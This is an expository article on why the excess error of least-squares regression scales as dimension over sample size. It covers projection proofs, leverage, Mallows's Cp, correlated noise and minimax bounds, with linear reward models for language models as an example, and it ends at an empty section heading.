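# Why linear regression error scales as dimension over sample size, and how far the rule holds for learned reward models

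## What is being fitted and how its error is measured

Linear regression predicts a number from several measurements by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results. The usual way to choose the weights is least squares, which *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) traces to Legendre in 1805 and Gauss in 1809.

Anyone fitting such a score to noisy data has to decide how many labelled examples to collect, for instance whether 500 are enough to bring the score within a tenth of a point of the right value or whether it takes 50,000. For least squares, when the underlying relation is linear, the expected squared error due to the limited sample is about σ²d/n, where d is the number of weights, n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Doubling the number of weights therefore doubles the data needed for the same accuracy. The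 formula describes only one of several quantities called "error".

### Features, coefficients and noise

The Columbia University *Machine learning lecture slides* (2020) use records of 750 Dartmouth students to predict college grade-point average (GPA) from two features, high-school GPA and SAT score. A third feature, equal to 1 for every student, allows the prediction to be nonzero when the other two features are zero.

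In general, X stands for the vector of features of one example and Y for its label, here the college GPA. The linear model is

Y = ⟨β*, X⟩ + ε

where ⟨β*, X⟩ is shorthand for β*₁X₁ + … + β*_d X_d. The entries of β* are the coefficients, one for each feature, and their number d is the dimension. With the constant included, d is 3 for the students. The last term, ε, is the noise: two students with the same high-school GPA and the same SAT score still finish college with different averages. The variance of the label around its true mean at a given input is the noise variance σ², and the simplest results take it to be the same at every input.

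The model has to be linear only in its coefficients, so it can still fit a curve. The slides give the example of a health outcome that depends on the squared distance of body temperature x from 98.6 °F. This squared distance, (x − 98.6)², equals x² − 197.2x + 9,721.96, which is a linear function of the features 1, x and x². A fit with three coefficients can therefore find the relation without anyone supplying the number 98.6.

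Ordinary least squares (OLS) takes n independent labelled examples and picks the coefficients β̂ that make the sum of squared misses on those examples as small as possible. Setting the derivatives to zero gives d linear equations in d unknowns, with the solution

β̂ = Σ̂⁻¹ · (1/n)(Y₁X₁ + … + YₙXₙ), where Σ̂ = (1/n)(X₁X₁ᵀ + … + XₙXₙᵀ).

Σ̂ is a d-by-d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the sample average of feature j times feature k. Its inverse exists only if the examples span the d-dimensional feature space, which takes at least d examples. With fewer, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data equally well.

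### Reward models as linear scores

Features can also come from inside a neural network, which is how linear regression enters the training of language models. A reward model is a function, fitted to human or AI judgments, that scores a response to a prompt. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a linear version, ηᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the vector of a language model's internal activations for prompt x and response y, and η holds one coefficient for each entry. The vector's length, d, is 768 for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, also treats the scoring step as a single row of weights.

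Many real reward models depart from the textbook setting by learning from comparisons between two responses, through the Bradley-Terry model, instead of from numerical ratings. The reward models in *CRISP* (2026), which concern cultural propriety, end in a linear score, but training also changes the language model that computes the features. The features therefore change during the fit, and the final weights are only a small part of what the data must determine.

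Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to OLS in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They adapt a language model to preference data, freeze it, and then fit five separate linear functions of its activations to two AI judges' ratings of accuracy, clarity and other qualities. But a sigmoid maps each output into the range from 1 to 5, and the loss is squared only for small errors, so the fit resembles OLS but isn't identical to it. Plain OLS would also have no unique solution here, because there are 18,800 rated responses for 30,720 features in the smaller language model and 49,152 in the larger.

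### Prediction error and excess error

The prediction error of a coefficient vector β is R(β) = E[(Y − ⟨β, X⟩)²], the average squared error on a new example from the same source as the training data. No β can reduce it to zero, because the new label also contains noise. The best linear predictor minimizes this error, and its coefficients are β* = Σ⁻¹E[YX] (Mourtada, 2020, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*). Here Σ = E[XXᵀ] is the population counterpart of Σ̂, with the products of input coordinates averaged over all inputs instead of the sample.

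The excess error of a fit is R(β̂) − R(β*), the part of its prediction error that better coefficients would have avoided. It depends on which training sample is drawn, so researchers usually study its expected value over samples. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size n that brings this expected value below a stated target.

A short calculation puts the excess error in a more useful form. Write δ = β̂ − β* for the error in the coefficients. On a new example the fit misses by

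Y − ⟨β̂, X⟩ = ε − ⟨δ, X⟩.

The square of this is ε² − 2ε⟨δ, X⟩ + ⟨δ, X⟩². Now average over new examples while holding the fit constant. The first term gives R(β*). The middle term gives −2δᵀE[εX], which is zero: if the leftover ε had any correlation with a feature, changing that feature's coefficient would lower the prediction error, and β* would not be the best. The last term gives δᵀE[XXᵀ]δ. Hence

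R(β̂) − R(β*) = (β̂ − β*)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β*).

The excess error is the squared gap between the fitted score and the best linear score, averaged over the input distribution. Σ weights each coefficient mistake by how much it changes predictions. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean squares of 1 and 0.01, and the fit gets both coefficients wrong by 0.5. The first mistake adds 0.25 to the excess error, and the second adds 0.0025.

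### Which error the formula describes

The rate σ²d/n measures error in squared units. In the Dartmouth data, the standard deviation of college GPA is 0.746. The slides group students by high-school GPA and predict each group's mean, which gives a mean squared error of 0.376 squared grade points on those same students. The square root, 0.613 grade points, is the typical size of a mistake. Compared with predicting the overall mean for everyone, this reduces the squared error by 32% and the typical mistake by 18%. Because the squared error falls as 1/n, halving the typical mistake takes four times as many examples.

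It also matters whether we take the square root of the excess error or of the prediction error. Suppose that raters' scores have a noise standard deviation of 1 point and that a fitted score has an excess error of 0.04. The fitted score then typically differs from the best linear score by √0.04 = 0.2 points. But when we test it against fresh ratings, the root of the prediction error rises only from 1 to √1.04, or about 1.02. A test error close to the noise level is therefore weak evidence that the fitted score is accurate to a tenth of a point.

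A fit can predict well and still have inaccurate coefficients. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. If the fit puts the first coefficient 1 too high and the second 1 too low, the mistakes nearly cancel on most inputs and the excess error is 0.02. If both are 1 too high, it is 3.98. The data therefore determine the sum of the coefficients quite well, but not their individual values. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) measures this effect with a variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features predict. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor is about 50, so the variance of each estimated coefficient is about 50 times what it would be if that feature were the only one in the fit. Interpreting individual coefficients therefore takes far more data than σ²d/n suggests, but scoring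 similar inputs accurately does not.

The error also depends on the inputs at which it is measured. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, distinguish two settings. In the Fixed-X setting, the test uses fresh labels at the training inputs, as if the same raters scored the same responses a second time. In the Random-X setting, the test examples are new draws from the distribution that produced the training set. The identity above applies to the Fixed-X setting if Σ is replaced with the sample table Σ̂. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that, for OLS, the expected error on new inputs is never smaller than the expected error at the training inputs, whatever the shape of the true relation, provided that the noise is independent of the inputs. Random-X is the relevant setting for a reward model, which has to score responses that no one has rated, but it assumes that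 those responses come from the same distribution as the training responses.

### When the linear model is correct

The calculation of the excess error used one property of ε, that its average product with every feature is zero (E[εX] = 0). This holds for the best linear predictor by construction, so it is not evidence that the relation is linear. A model is well-specified if it meets the stronger condition E[ε | X] = 0, which means the noise averages to zero at each input and the true mean of the label at X is exactly ⟨β*, X⟩.

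An exercise in *Linear Model and Extensions* shows the gap between the two conditions. Let x have a standard normal distribution and let y be x³ plus independent noise. The best straight line is 3x, since E[x·x³] = 3 and E[x²] = 1. The residual, x³ − 3x plus the noise, has mean zero and is uncorrelated with x, but it can still be predicted from x. On average, the line is too high by 2 at x = 1 and too low by 2 at x = 2. The squared distance between the true mean and the line, averaged over all inputs, is 6. This is the approximation error, and more data cannot reduce it as long as the fit stays linear in x.

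Excess error is measured from the best linear predictor, so it leaves that 6 out. A linear fit to the cubic data can have an excess error near zero and still be badly wrong about the mean of y at most inputs. When the model is misspecified, the best line also depends on the distribution of the inputs, as *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) emphasises, so a change in that distribution changes the target of the fit.

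A linear model is well-specified if the mean rating is linear in the features, even if the noise variance differs between answers. For example, raters may agree closely about a plainly wrong answer but disagree widely about a witty one. The exact form of the rate requires both a well-specified model and constant noise variance.

### One coefficient, and the general rate

The simplest case has a single feature that equals 1 for every example. The one coefficient is the mean μ of the label, and OLS estimates it by averaging the n observed labels. The error of this average is (ε₁ + … + εₙ)/n. Squaring the sum gives n squared terms, which each average σ², and products of different noise terms, which average to zero because the noise terms are independent with mean zero. The expected squared error is therefore nσ²/n² = σ²/n. Because Σ is the number 1 here, this is also the expected excess error.

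For college GPA, σ² is 0.746², or about 0.557. The average of ten randomly chosen students has an expected squared error of 0.056, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.24 grade points. With 750 students, the typical miss falls to 0.027. According to the slides, the Dartmouth students are not really a random sample, so 0.027 is the best a sample of that size could achieve.

If we sort the students by high-school GPA into d groups of equal size and estimate the mean of each group, we are fitting a linear regression with d features, each equal to 1 inside its own group and 0 elsewhere. The same n readings are now split among d coefficients, so each group mean is estimated from only n/d of them. Its expected squared error is therefore σ² divided by n/d, which is σ²d/n.

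Features in practice overlap, correlate and take continuous values, so the data cannot be divided this cleanly, but the answer stays the same. For a well-specified linear model with constant noise variance, the expected excess error of OLS is exactly σ²d/n at the training inputs, and close to σ²d/n on new inputs from a well-behaved distribution when n is much larger than d. The formula does not depend on the true coefficients or the correlations among the features.

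## Why the error is dimension over sample size when the inputs are fixed

The student groups example gave an error of σ²d/n for features that divide the examples into separate groups. To get the same result for any d features, we hold the n training inputs fixed and let only the labels vary. This setup applies when an experimenter sets the temperature of each run, one of the cases in *Lecture notes on ordinary least squares* (2022). It also applies to randomly drawn inputs, once they have been drawn. The result is then an average over the labels that those inputs might have received.

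The lecture notes *Linear Regression Model* treat the problem as noise removal. In their example, the labels are the noisy grey values of the 256 pixels in an image of a digit, and the features are d other images from a library. The task is to recover the original image as a weighted sum of the library images, so only the error at those 256 pixels matters.

### The projection argument

Stack the n labels in a column y and the n noise terms in a column ε, and let Φ be the n-by-d matrix whose i-th row holds the features of example i. The matrix Σ̂ from the previous section is then ΦᵀΦ/n. Each choice of coefficients β produces a column of n fitted values, Φβ. As β varies, these columns fill a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others. Least squares picks the point in this subspace closest to y. Inserting the OLS solution gives

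ŷ = Φβ̂ = Py, where P = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ.

The matrix P is an orthogonal projection. It leaves any column in the subspace unchanged and sends any column perpendicular to the subspace to zero. This is algebra, so it holds for any labels.

Linearity enters at the next step. If y = Φβ* + ε, the signal Φβ* already lies in the subspace, so PΦβ* = Φβ* and

ŷ = Φβ* + Pε.

The fitted values miss the true means by Pε, the part of the noise that lies in the subspace. The true coefficients have dropped out. Since P is symmetric and PP = P, the average squared miss is

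(1/n)‖Pε‖² = (1/n) εᵀPε = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ.

Now take the expected value over the noise. When i and j are different examples, E[εᵢεⱼ] is zero because the noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated between examples. That leaves the n terms PᵢᵢE[εᵢ²]. Equal variances let us replace every E[εᵢ²] with σ², so the expected error is σ²/n times the sum of the diagonal entries of P. This sum is the trace of P, and a trace stays the same when we move the first matrix in a product to the end:

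tr(P) = tr(Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ) = tr((ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΦ) = tr(I_d) = d.

The expected excess error at the training inputs is therefore exactly σ²d/n.

The noise column has an expected squared length of nσ², spread evenly over n perpendicular directions. The fitted values can pick up noise in only d of them. With n = 100, d = 10 and σ² = 1, the expected squared length is 100. The fitted values pick up 10 of this, and dividing by the 100 examples gives an excess error of 0.1.

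### What happens when an assumption fails

In *Fixed Design and Least Squares*, Kakade measures error relative to the best linear fit to the true means at the training inputs, and obtains σ²d/n without assuming that the means are linear. If they are not linear, the total error also includes the approximation error of that fit.

Noise with a nonzero mean is a more serious problem. If every rater scores 0.2 points too high and the model includes a constant feature, the whole shift lies in the subspace, so P leaves it unchanged. The shift adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error, whatever the sample size.

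When the noise variance σᵢ² differs between examples, the excess error is (1/n)ΣPᵢᵢσᵢ². Pᵢᵢ is the leverage of example i, which is how much the fitted value at its input rises when its label rises by 1. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d. Suppose half of 100 examples have variance 1.5 and leverage 0.15, and the other half have variance 0.5 and leverage 0.05. The average variance is still 1 and the leverages still add up to 10, but the excess error is 0.125 instead of 0.1 because the noisier labels have more influence. If no variance exceeds σ², Kakade's σ²d/n becomes an upper limit on the excess error.

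The proof does not need normally distributed noise. If the noise is normal, though, ‖Pε‖²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with mean d and variance 2d, so we can also calculate how far the error in a single sample may depart from the average. In the example with d = 10, the excess error has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. For a wider class of noise with thin tails, *Linear Regression Model* gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ and is proportional to σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n. Greater confidence therefore adds a term to the dimension instead of multiplying it, and for 99% confidence that term is about 4.6.

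### The same answer from separate averages

The group-means calculation from the previous section is a special case of this proof, because projecting y replaces every label with the mean of its group. With d groups of equal size, each label has a weight of d/n in its own group's mean, so each of the n leverages is d/n and they sum to d.

The groups need not be equal in size. The mean of a group of n_j examples has error σ²/n_j, which counts n_j times in the average over all n examples, so every group contributes σ²/n whatever its size. Suppose that 91 of 100 examples fall in one group and the other nine each form a group of their own. With σ² = 1, the error is 1/91 at each of the 91 examples and 1 at each of the nine. The average is (91 × 1/91 + 9 × 1)/100 = 0.1, the same as for ten groups of ten, even though the error is 91 times as large for the rare kinds of input as for the common one.

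For features that are not group labels, we can choose d perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the feature columns. The fitted values are then a sum of d pieces, one along each vector, and each piece has an expected squared error of σ². The total is σ²d, and dividing by n gives σ²d/n again.

### Correlated and rescaled features

The projection depends only on the subspace that the features span. If we replace Φ with ΦA for any invertible matrix A, the coefficients change but the fitted values do not (proving this is an exercise in *Lecture notes on ordinary least squares*). So every prediction stays the same if we record SAT scores in hundreds of points, or replace two features with their sum and difference.

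The coefficient errors do change, because their expected squares add up to σ² times the trace of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. For the two features with a correlation of 0.99 in the previous section, this total is about 50 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, while the excess prediction error is 2σ²/n in both cases.

Suppose there are 100 examples and σ² = 1. The coefficient error can be split into a direction that moves both coefficients together and one that moves them oppositely. The inputs have a variance of 1.99 along the shared direction, so the expected squared coefficient error there is 1/199. Along the opposite direction, the variance is only 0.01 and the expected squared error is 1. Each direction's contribution to the expected squared prediction error is its expected squared coefficient error times its input variance, which is 0.01 in both cases. The large coefficient error along the opposite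 direction therefore has little effect on the training predictions.

This is convenient for features from a neural network, which often have no natural set of axes. Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, study networks that learn features from unlabelled data. Many training objectives of this kind depend only on similarities between feature vectors, so they determine the features only up to a rotation. Tinati and Tu prove that rotating the features does not change the predictor that least squares then fits to labelled data.

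### Training error and fresh labels

The residuals, y − ŷ, equal (I − P)ε, the part of the noise that the projection removes. This part lies in the remaining n − d directions, so the expected residual sum of squares (RSS) is σ²(n − d). Dividing by n gives an expected training error of σ²(n − d)/n.

Now suppose the same inputs receive fresh labels with new, independent noise ε′. The fit's error on these labels is ε′ − Pε. The two terms are independent with mean zero, so their expected squares add, giving an expected mean squared error of σ² + σ²d/n, or σ²(n + d)/n. In the running example, the training error is 0.9 and the fresh-label error is 1.1, with the true noise variance of 1 halfway between them.

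Fitting the noise moves the fitted values closer to the training labels, which lowers the training error by σ²d/n. It also moves them away from the true means, which raises the error on fresh labels by the same amount, so the gap between the two errors is 2σ²d/n.

Bach checked the formula by simulation, fitting a polynomial with six coefficients to noisy points from a quadratic curve. With 1,000 points, the training error was 0.06, which is a good estimate of σ² at that size. For ten points, the formula predicts a training error of 0.06 × 4/10 = 0.024, and the simulated sample gave 0.02. Averaged over 32 repetitions, the excess error at fixed inputs stayed close to σ²d/n at every sample size.

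Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, calls the gap between the two errors optimism. In one example, a logistic regression with two coefficients used distance to predict whether a professional football player's field-goal attempts succeeded. It misclassified 31 of the 100 kicks used to fit it, and Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by 0.012. For a fit to 20 of the kicks, the estimated optimism was 0.066. Logistic regression does not follow the exact formula for OLS, but the estimated optimism grew about fivefold when the sample shrank fivefold.

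For squared error, Rosset and Tibshirani give a general form of optimism as (2/n)ΣCov(Yᵢ, Ŷᵢ), where Ŷᵢ is the fitted value for example i. The covariance measures how strongly each label affects its own prediction. In OLS it equals σ² times the leverage, and the leverages sum to d, so the optimism is 2σ²d/n. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) derives that the trace of H replaces d for other methods that compute fitted values as a fixed matrix H times the labels.

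### Mallows's Cp

Training error is a poor guide to which features to include, because an extra feature never increases it. Adding back the expected optimism corrects for this. If a model uses p of the available features, we can estimate its error on fresh labels by RSS/n + 2σ̂²p/n, where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance. STATS 413's *Mallow's Cp derivation* (2024) obtains this penalty from the same trace calculation. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, used an equivalent scale:

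Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p.

If the p features are sufficient, RSS is about (n − p)σ² and Cp is about p. Leaving out a useful feature adds approximation error to RSS and raises Cp above p. Suppose all ten features in the running example give an RSS of 90, so Cp is 10. If dropping four of them raises RSS to 97, Cp falls to 9 and the estimated fresh-label error falls from 1.10 to 1.09. If RSS rises to 110 instead, Cp is 22, and at least one of the four was worth keeping.

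Mallows warned against simply choosing the subset with the lowest Cp. For uncorrelated features and a large sample, this rule keeps every feature whose estimated coefficient is more than √2 standard errors from zero. It keeps a useless feature 15.7% of the time, and it can drop a useful one. In the worst case, where each true coefficient is 1.88 standard errors from zero, the expected error is 65% higher than with all the features. The d in σ²d/n is the number of features chosen before looking at the labels, so after a search through many subsets, the expected error is higher than the formula gives for the size of the chosen subset.

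Cp is also a poor guide to whether one particular sample was lucky. According to *Cross-validation* (2021), it estimates the average error over possible training labels better than it estimates the error of the model actually fitted. In large samples, Cp is uncorrelated with the fitted model's own error.

### Estimating the noise variance

The formula needs σ², which is rarely known in advance. Because RSS has an expected value of σ²(n − d), dividing it by n − d gives an estimate that is right on average:

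σ̂² = RSS/(n − d).

In the running example, this estimate is 90/90 = 1, while dividing by n would give 0.9. With normal noise, the standard deviation of the estimate is σ²√(2/(n − d)), or about 15% of σ² here. As d approaches n, few directions remain for estimating the noise. At d = n, the fit passes through every label and RSS is zero however noisy the labels are.

The estimate relies on the linear model being right, since approximation error also ends up in the residuals. Cp cannot detect this problem in the full model if σ̂² comes from that model. RSS/σ̂² is then n − d by construction, so Cp equals d for any data, as Mallows pointed out.

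### Redundant features

Suppose that the features include a constant and ten group indicators. The indicators add up to the constant, so the eleven columns of Φ span only ten independent directions, and its rank r is ten. Infinitely many coefficient vectors give the same best fit, but the fitted values are unique because the subspace has only one closest point to y. The projection has trace r, which replaces d throughout, so the excess error is σ²r/n, the training error is σ²(n − r)/n and the noise estimate is RSS/(n − r). Adding an exact duplicate of a feature doesn't change r, so it doesn't increase the excess error.

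Restrictions on the coefficients also reduce the count. *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs* (2020) shows that m independent linear restrictions on p coefficients reduce the optimism to 2σ²(p − m)/n on the scale used here. For example, requiring two coefficients to be equal removes one dimension, but it introduces approximation error if the requirement is false.

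The rank cannot exceed n. If there are more features than examples and the rank reaches n, P is the identity matrix and the fitted values equal the labels. The training error is then zero, the excess error is σ² and the fresh-label error is 2σ². Plain OLS on the Multi-Head ProbeRM data would give the same result if the responses' feature vectors were linearly independent.

### Correlated noise

Ratings by the same person often share an error, because some raters are lenient and others strict. The cross terms in the proof are then no longer zero, and the expected excess error is tr(PΩ)/n, where Ω is the n-by-n covariance matrix of the noise. The error now depends on which directions the features span, as well as how many.

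Suppose ten raters each score ten responses, each rater on a different topic. The noise variance is 1, half from the rater's leniency and half from independent noise, so two scores by the same rater have a noise correlation of 0.5. If the features are the ten topics, each fitted value is the mean of one rater's scores. Its expected squared error is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, compared with σ²d/n = 0.1. For a feature that averages to zero over each rater's responses, the leniency would cancel out, and the feature would contribute half the usual error.

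The residuals don't show the effect of leniency, because it shifts all of a rater's scores together and the topic means absorb it. The expected RSS is therefore only 45, and the noise estimate is 45/90 = 0.5. This implies an excess error of 0.05, one-eleventh of the true value. Adding the Cp penalty gives an estimated fresh-label error of 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. That would be correct if the same raters scored the same responses again with the same leniency, but with ten new raters the error would be 1.55.

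*Unbiased Estimation of Structured Prediction Error* (2023) accounts for this difference with a more general optimism term that also depends on the covariance between the fresh labels and the predictions. *Trees-Based Models for Correlated Data* (2021) notes that correlated data can also bias ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on examples left out of the fit.

Correlation does not always increase the error. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, studied fits with more features than examples. They proved that the expected error due to noise depends on Ω only through the average noise variance, tr(Ω)/n, under two conditions. The noise must be independent of the features, and rotating the n examples must leave the distribution of the feature matrix unchanged. Independent normal features with mean zero meet the second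 condition. With fewer features than examples, the same symmetry makes P average to (d/n)I over the possible inputs, so the expected excess error at the training inputs is again d/n times the average variance. But a constant feature breaks the symmetry, as does assigning topics to raters in blocks.

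## The error on new inputs, and why no method does better

The expected excess error of σ²d/n applies to the inputs in the training sample, but a fitted score is mostly used on other inputs. The average error on those is higher, because the sample may contain little information about some direction in which new inputs vary.

Suppose two groups are equally common, σ² is 1, and we estimate both group means from ten examples. If the sample splits 5–5, each mean has an expected squared error of 1/5, so the error on a new input is 0.2. If it splits 8–2, the errors are 1/8 and 1/2. New inputs still come equally often from the two groups, so their average error is 0.3125. At the training inputs, the average error is 0.2 for both splits. No split gives less than 0.2 on new inputs, so random variation in the split can only raise the average error there.

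### The exact formula

To get the error for any features, we substitute Yᵢ = ⟨β*, Xᵢ⟩ + εᵢ into the OLS solution. The true coefficients cancel, leaving

β̂ − β* = Σ̂⁻¹ · (1/n)(ε₁X₁ + … + εₙXₙ).

For a given set of training inputs and constant noise variance, this coefficient error has mean zero and covariance matrix σ²Σ̂⁻¹/n. The excess error on new inputs is (β̂ − β*)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β*), and its expected value is the trace of that covariance matrix times Σ. Averaging over the training inputs as well gives

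expected excess error = (σ²/n) · E[Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ)].

If Σ̂ were equal to Σ, the trace would be d and the error would be σ²d/n. In general, we can rescale the features so that Σ is the identity matrix without changing any prediction. The trace is then the sum of 1/λⱼ, where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of Σ̂, the sample mean squares along d perpendicular directions. The λⱼ are 1 on average, but a value below 1 raises the sum by more than a value equally far above 1 lowers it. For the 8–2 split, the λⱼ are 1.6 and 0.4, so their reciprocals add up to 3.125 instead of 2, and dividing by the ten examples gives 0.3125 again.

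The mismatch between Σ̂ and Σ shrinks as the sample grows. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011) describe it in *Random Design Analysis of Ridge Regression* as essentially a second-order effect once n is large enough.

### Inputs with a normal distribution

If the features have a joint normal distribution with mean zero, the expected trace has a simple form. Duraisamy (2021), in *‘Basic’ Generalization Error Bounds for Least Squares Regression with Well-specified Models*, derives it step by step. After the rescaling, ΦᵀΦ is a sum of n matrices XᵢXᵢᵀ built from independent standard normal vectors. Such a sum has what statisticians call a Wishart distribution, and the mean of its inverse is I/(n − d − 1) if n is greater than d + 1. The trace of this mean is d/(n − d − 1), so

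expected excess error = σ²d/(n − d − 1).

The denominator comes from the same geometry as the projection proof. The j-th diagonal entry of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of feature column j that is orthogonal to the other d − 1 columns. That part lies in a space of n − d + 1 dimensions, and its squared length has a chi-square distribution with that many degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2), so the mean here is 1/(n − d − 1). Each added feature therefore leaves one fewer dimension for distinguishing each of the other features from the rest.

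When n = d + 1, OLS still gives a finite answer in almost every sample, but the leftover part of a column is very short often enough to make the expected error infinite. Duraisamy also finds that the squared prediction error has a finite variance only if n is greater than d + 3. So when n is only slightly larger than d + 1, an average over simulated samples is an unreliable guide to the expected error.

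A constant feature does not fit the assumption that inputs are normal with mean zero, but it barely changes the error. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the expected excess error is 0.1124 for ten normal features and 0.1121 for nine normal features and a constant.

Duraisamy credits the formula to Breiman and Freedman's *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (1983), which found that the best number of variables is a small fraction of the number of data points. The formula helps explain this. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the eleventh feature raises the expected error on new inputs by 0.013, while the ninety-first raises it by 1.375. At the training inputs, each adds 0.01. A feature worth including in a small model may therefore add more error than it removes in a large one.

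### Why no method has a lower worst-case error

This extra error does not come from a flaw in OLS. Mourtada considers every method that turns n examples into a coefficient vector and judges each one by its worst-case expected excess error. The worst case is taken over all vectors β* and all noise distributions with mean zero and variance at most σ² at each input. The lowest worst-case error that any method can reach is called the minimax risk.

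Mourtada's theorem requires that n be at least d and that the input distribution be non-degenerate, meaning that a sample of at least d inputs determines all d coefficients with probability 1. Under these conditions the minimax risk is exactly (σ²/n)·E[Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ)], and OLS attains it. The theorem holds for each non-degenerate input distribution and noise level separately, so even a method designed around the true Σ and σ² cannot have a lower worst-case risk than OLS. Tsybakov showed in 2003 that the minimax risk is σ²d/n up to unspecified constant factors when the labels are bounded.

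The proof replaces the worst case with an average. Suppose nature draws the d entries of β* independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/(λn), and that the noise is also normal. A method's worst-case error can't be lower than its average error over these draws. For squared error, the lowest average comes from the expected value of β* given the data. With this normal prior, that value is the ridge regression estimate, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero:

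β̂_λ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ · (1/n)(Y₁X₁ + … + YₙXₙ).

The Bayes estimator's average error is (σ²/n)·E[Tr((Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ)]. For any positive λ, this is a lower bound on the worst-case error of every method. As the prior variance goes to infinity, λ goes to zero and the bound rises to the OLS error. With noise variance σ², OLS has this error at every β*, so its worst-case error equals the bound's limiting value.

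Estimating a single mean from 100 labels with σ² = 1 illustrates the limit. The plain average has an error of 0.01. If the true mean comes from a prior with variance 0.01, the best possible average error is 0.005. With a prior variance of 1, it is 0.0099. The prior helps less as it widens, and the best possible error approaches that of the plain average.

### Leverage and a lower bound for every input distribution

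The trace formula depends on the whole distribution of Σ̂. Mourtada rewrites it in terms of leverage. Take a new input X and let h = Xᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹X. The expected squared error of the prediction at X is σ²h. Now add X to the sample as example n + 1, and let ℓ be its leverage there. The added example changes ΦᵀΦ to ΦᵀΦ + XXᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of such a sum gives ℓ = h/(1 + h). Solving for h and averaging over all inputs, we get

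expected excess error = σ² · E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)].

An input with leverage 0.1 contributes 0.11σ², while one with leverage 0.9 contributes 9σ². The second input lies in a direction that the other n examples barely cover, so its label would almost completely determine the enlarged fit's prediction there.

The average leverage does not depend on the input distribution. The n + 1 leverages add up to d, and since all the inputs come from the same source, each has the same expected leverage, d/(n + 1). The function ℓ/(1 − ℓ) curves upward, so its average is at least its value at the average leverage. Substituting d/(n + 1) for ℓ gives

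expected excess error ≥ σ²d/(n − d + 1).

No input distribution brings the error below this value, and the error comes close to it only if the inputs have nearly equal leverages. For example, if half of the inputs have leverage 0.05 and half have 0.15, the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is 0.115, compared with 0.111 if all have leverage 0.1.

The error for normally distributed inputs is very close to the lower bound, with n − d − 1 in the denominator instead of n − d + 1. Rescaled normal inputs are equally likely to point in any direction and, when d is large, have almost the same length, so their leverages are nearly equal. Mourtada concludes that normal inputs are almost the easiest possible. A calculation that assumes normal inputs is therefore optimistic for real features.

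For n = 100 and σ² = 1, the expected excess errors are:

| Features (d) | Training inputs, σ²d/n | New inputs, lower bound σ²d/(n − d + 1) | New inputs, normal distribution σ²d/(n − d − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 8.2 | 10 |

For normal inputs and 100 examples, σ²d/n is about 11% too low with 10 features, too low by half with 50, and too low by a factor of 11 with 90.

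In that last case the training error is also misleading. Its expected value is 0.1, while the prediction error on new examples is 11, of which 1 is noise in the new labels. Adding Mallows's penalty, which adjusts the training error to estimate the error on fresh labels at the same inputs, raises the estimate only to 1.9.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, checked formulas of this kind by simulation. The formulas agreed with the results for normal inputs but understated the error in small samples for inputs with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common. The leverage identity suggests that this happens because a few extreme inputs have high leverage, which raises the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ).

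### What prior knowledge of the coefficients can gain

Mourtada's worst case includes coefficients of any size. Someone who knows that the coefficients are small can do better than OLS. With 50 normal features and 100 examples, OLS has an expected excess error of 1.02 times the noise variance. Ignoring the data and predicting zero for every input has an excess error equal to the mean square of the true score, ⟨β*, X⟩, so it beats OLS when that mean square is below 1.02 times the noise variance.

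Ridge regression is a compromise between the two. In the example with a single mean and 100 labels, ridge with λ = 1 halves the plain average. If the true mean is typically around 0.1 in size, this halves the expected error, from 0.01 to 0.005. But if that prior assumption is wrong and the true mean is 1, the error rises to 0.2525, about 25 times that of OLS.

Although OLS is minimax optimal, another estimator can have a lower expected error at every β*. The James–Stein estimator does so when the inputs are fixed, the noise is normal with known variance, and there are at least three coefficients. It shrinks the coefficients by an amount that depends on the data. Its advantage approaches zero as the true coefficients grow, so its worst-case error is no lower than that of OLS.

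When d > n, the minimax risk over all β* is infinite because the data cannot determine every coefficient. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules* (2025) avoids this by restricting the coefficients to an ellipsoid, which limits their size in every direction.

### Samples that miss a direction

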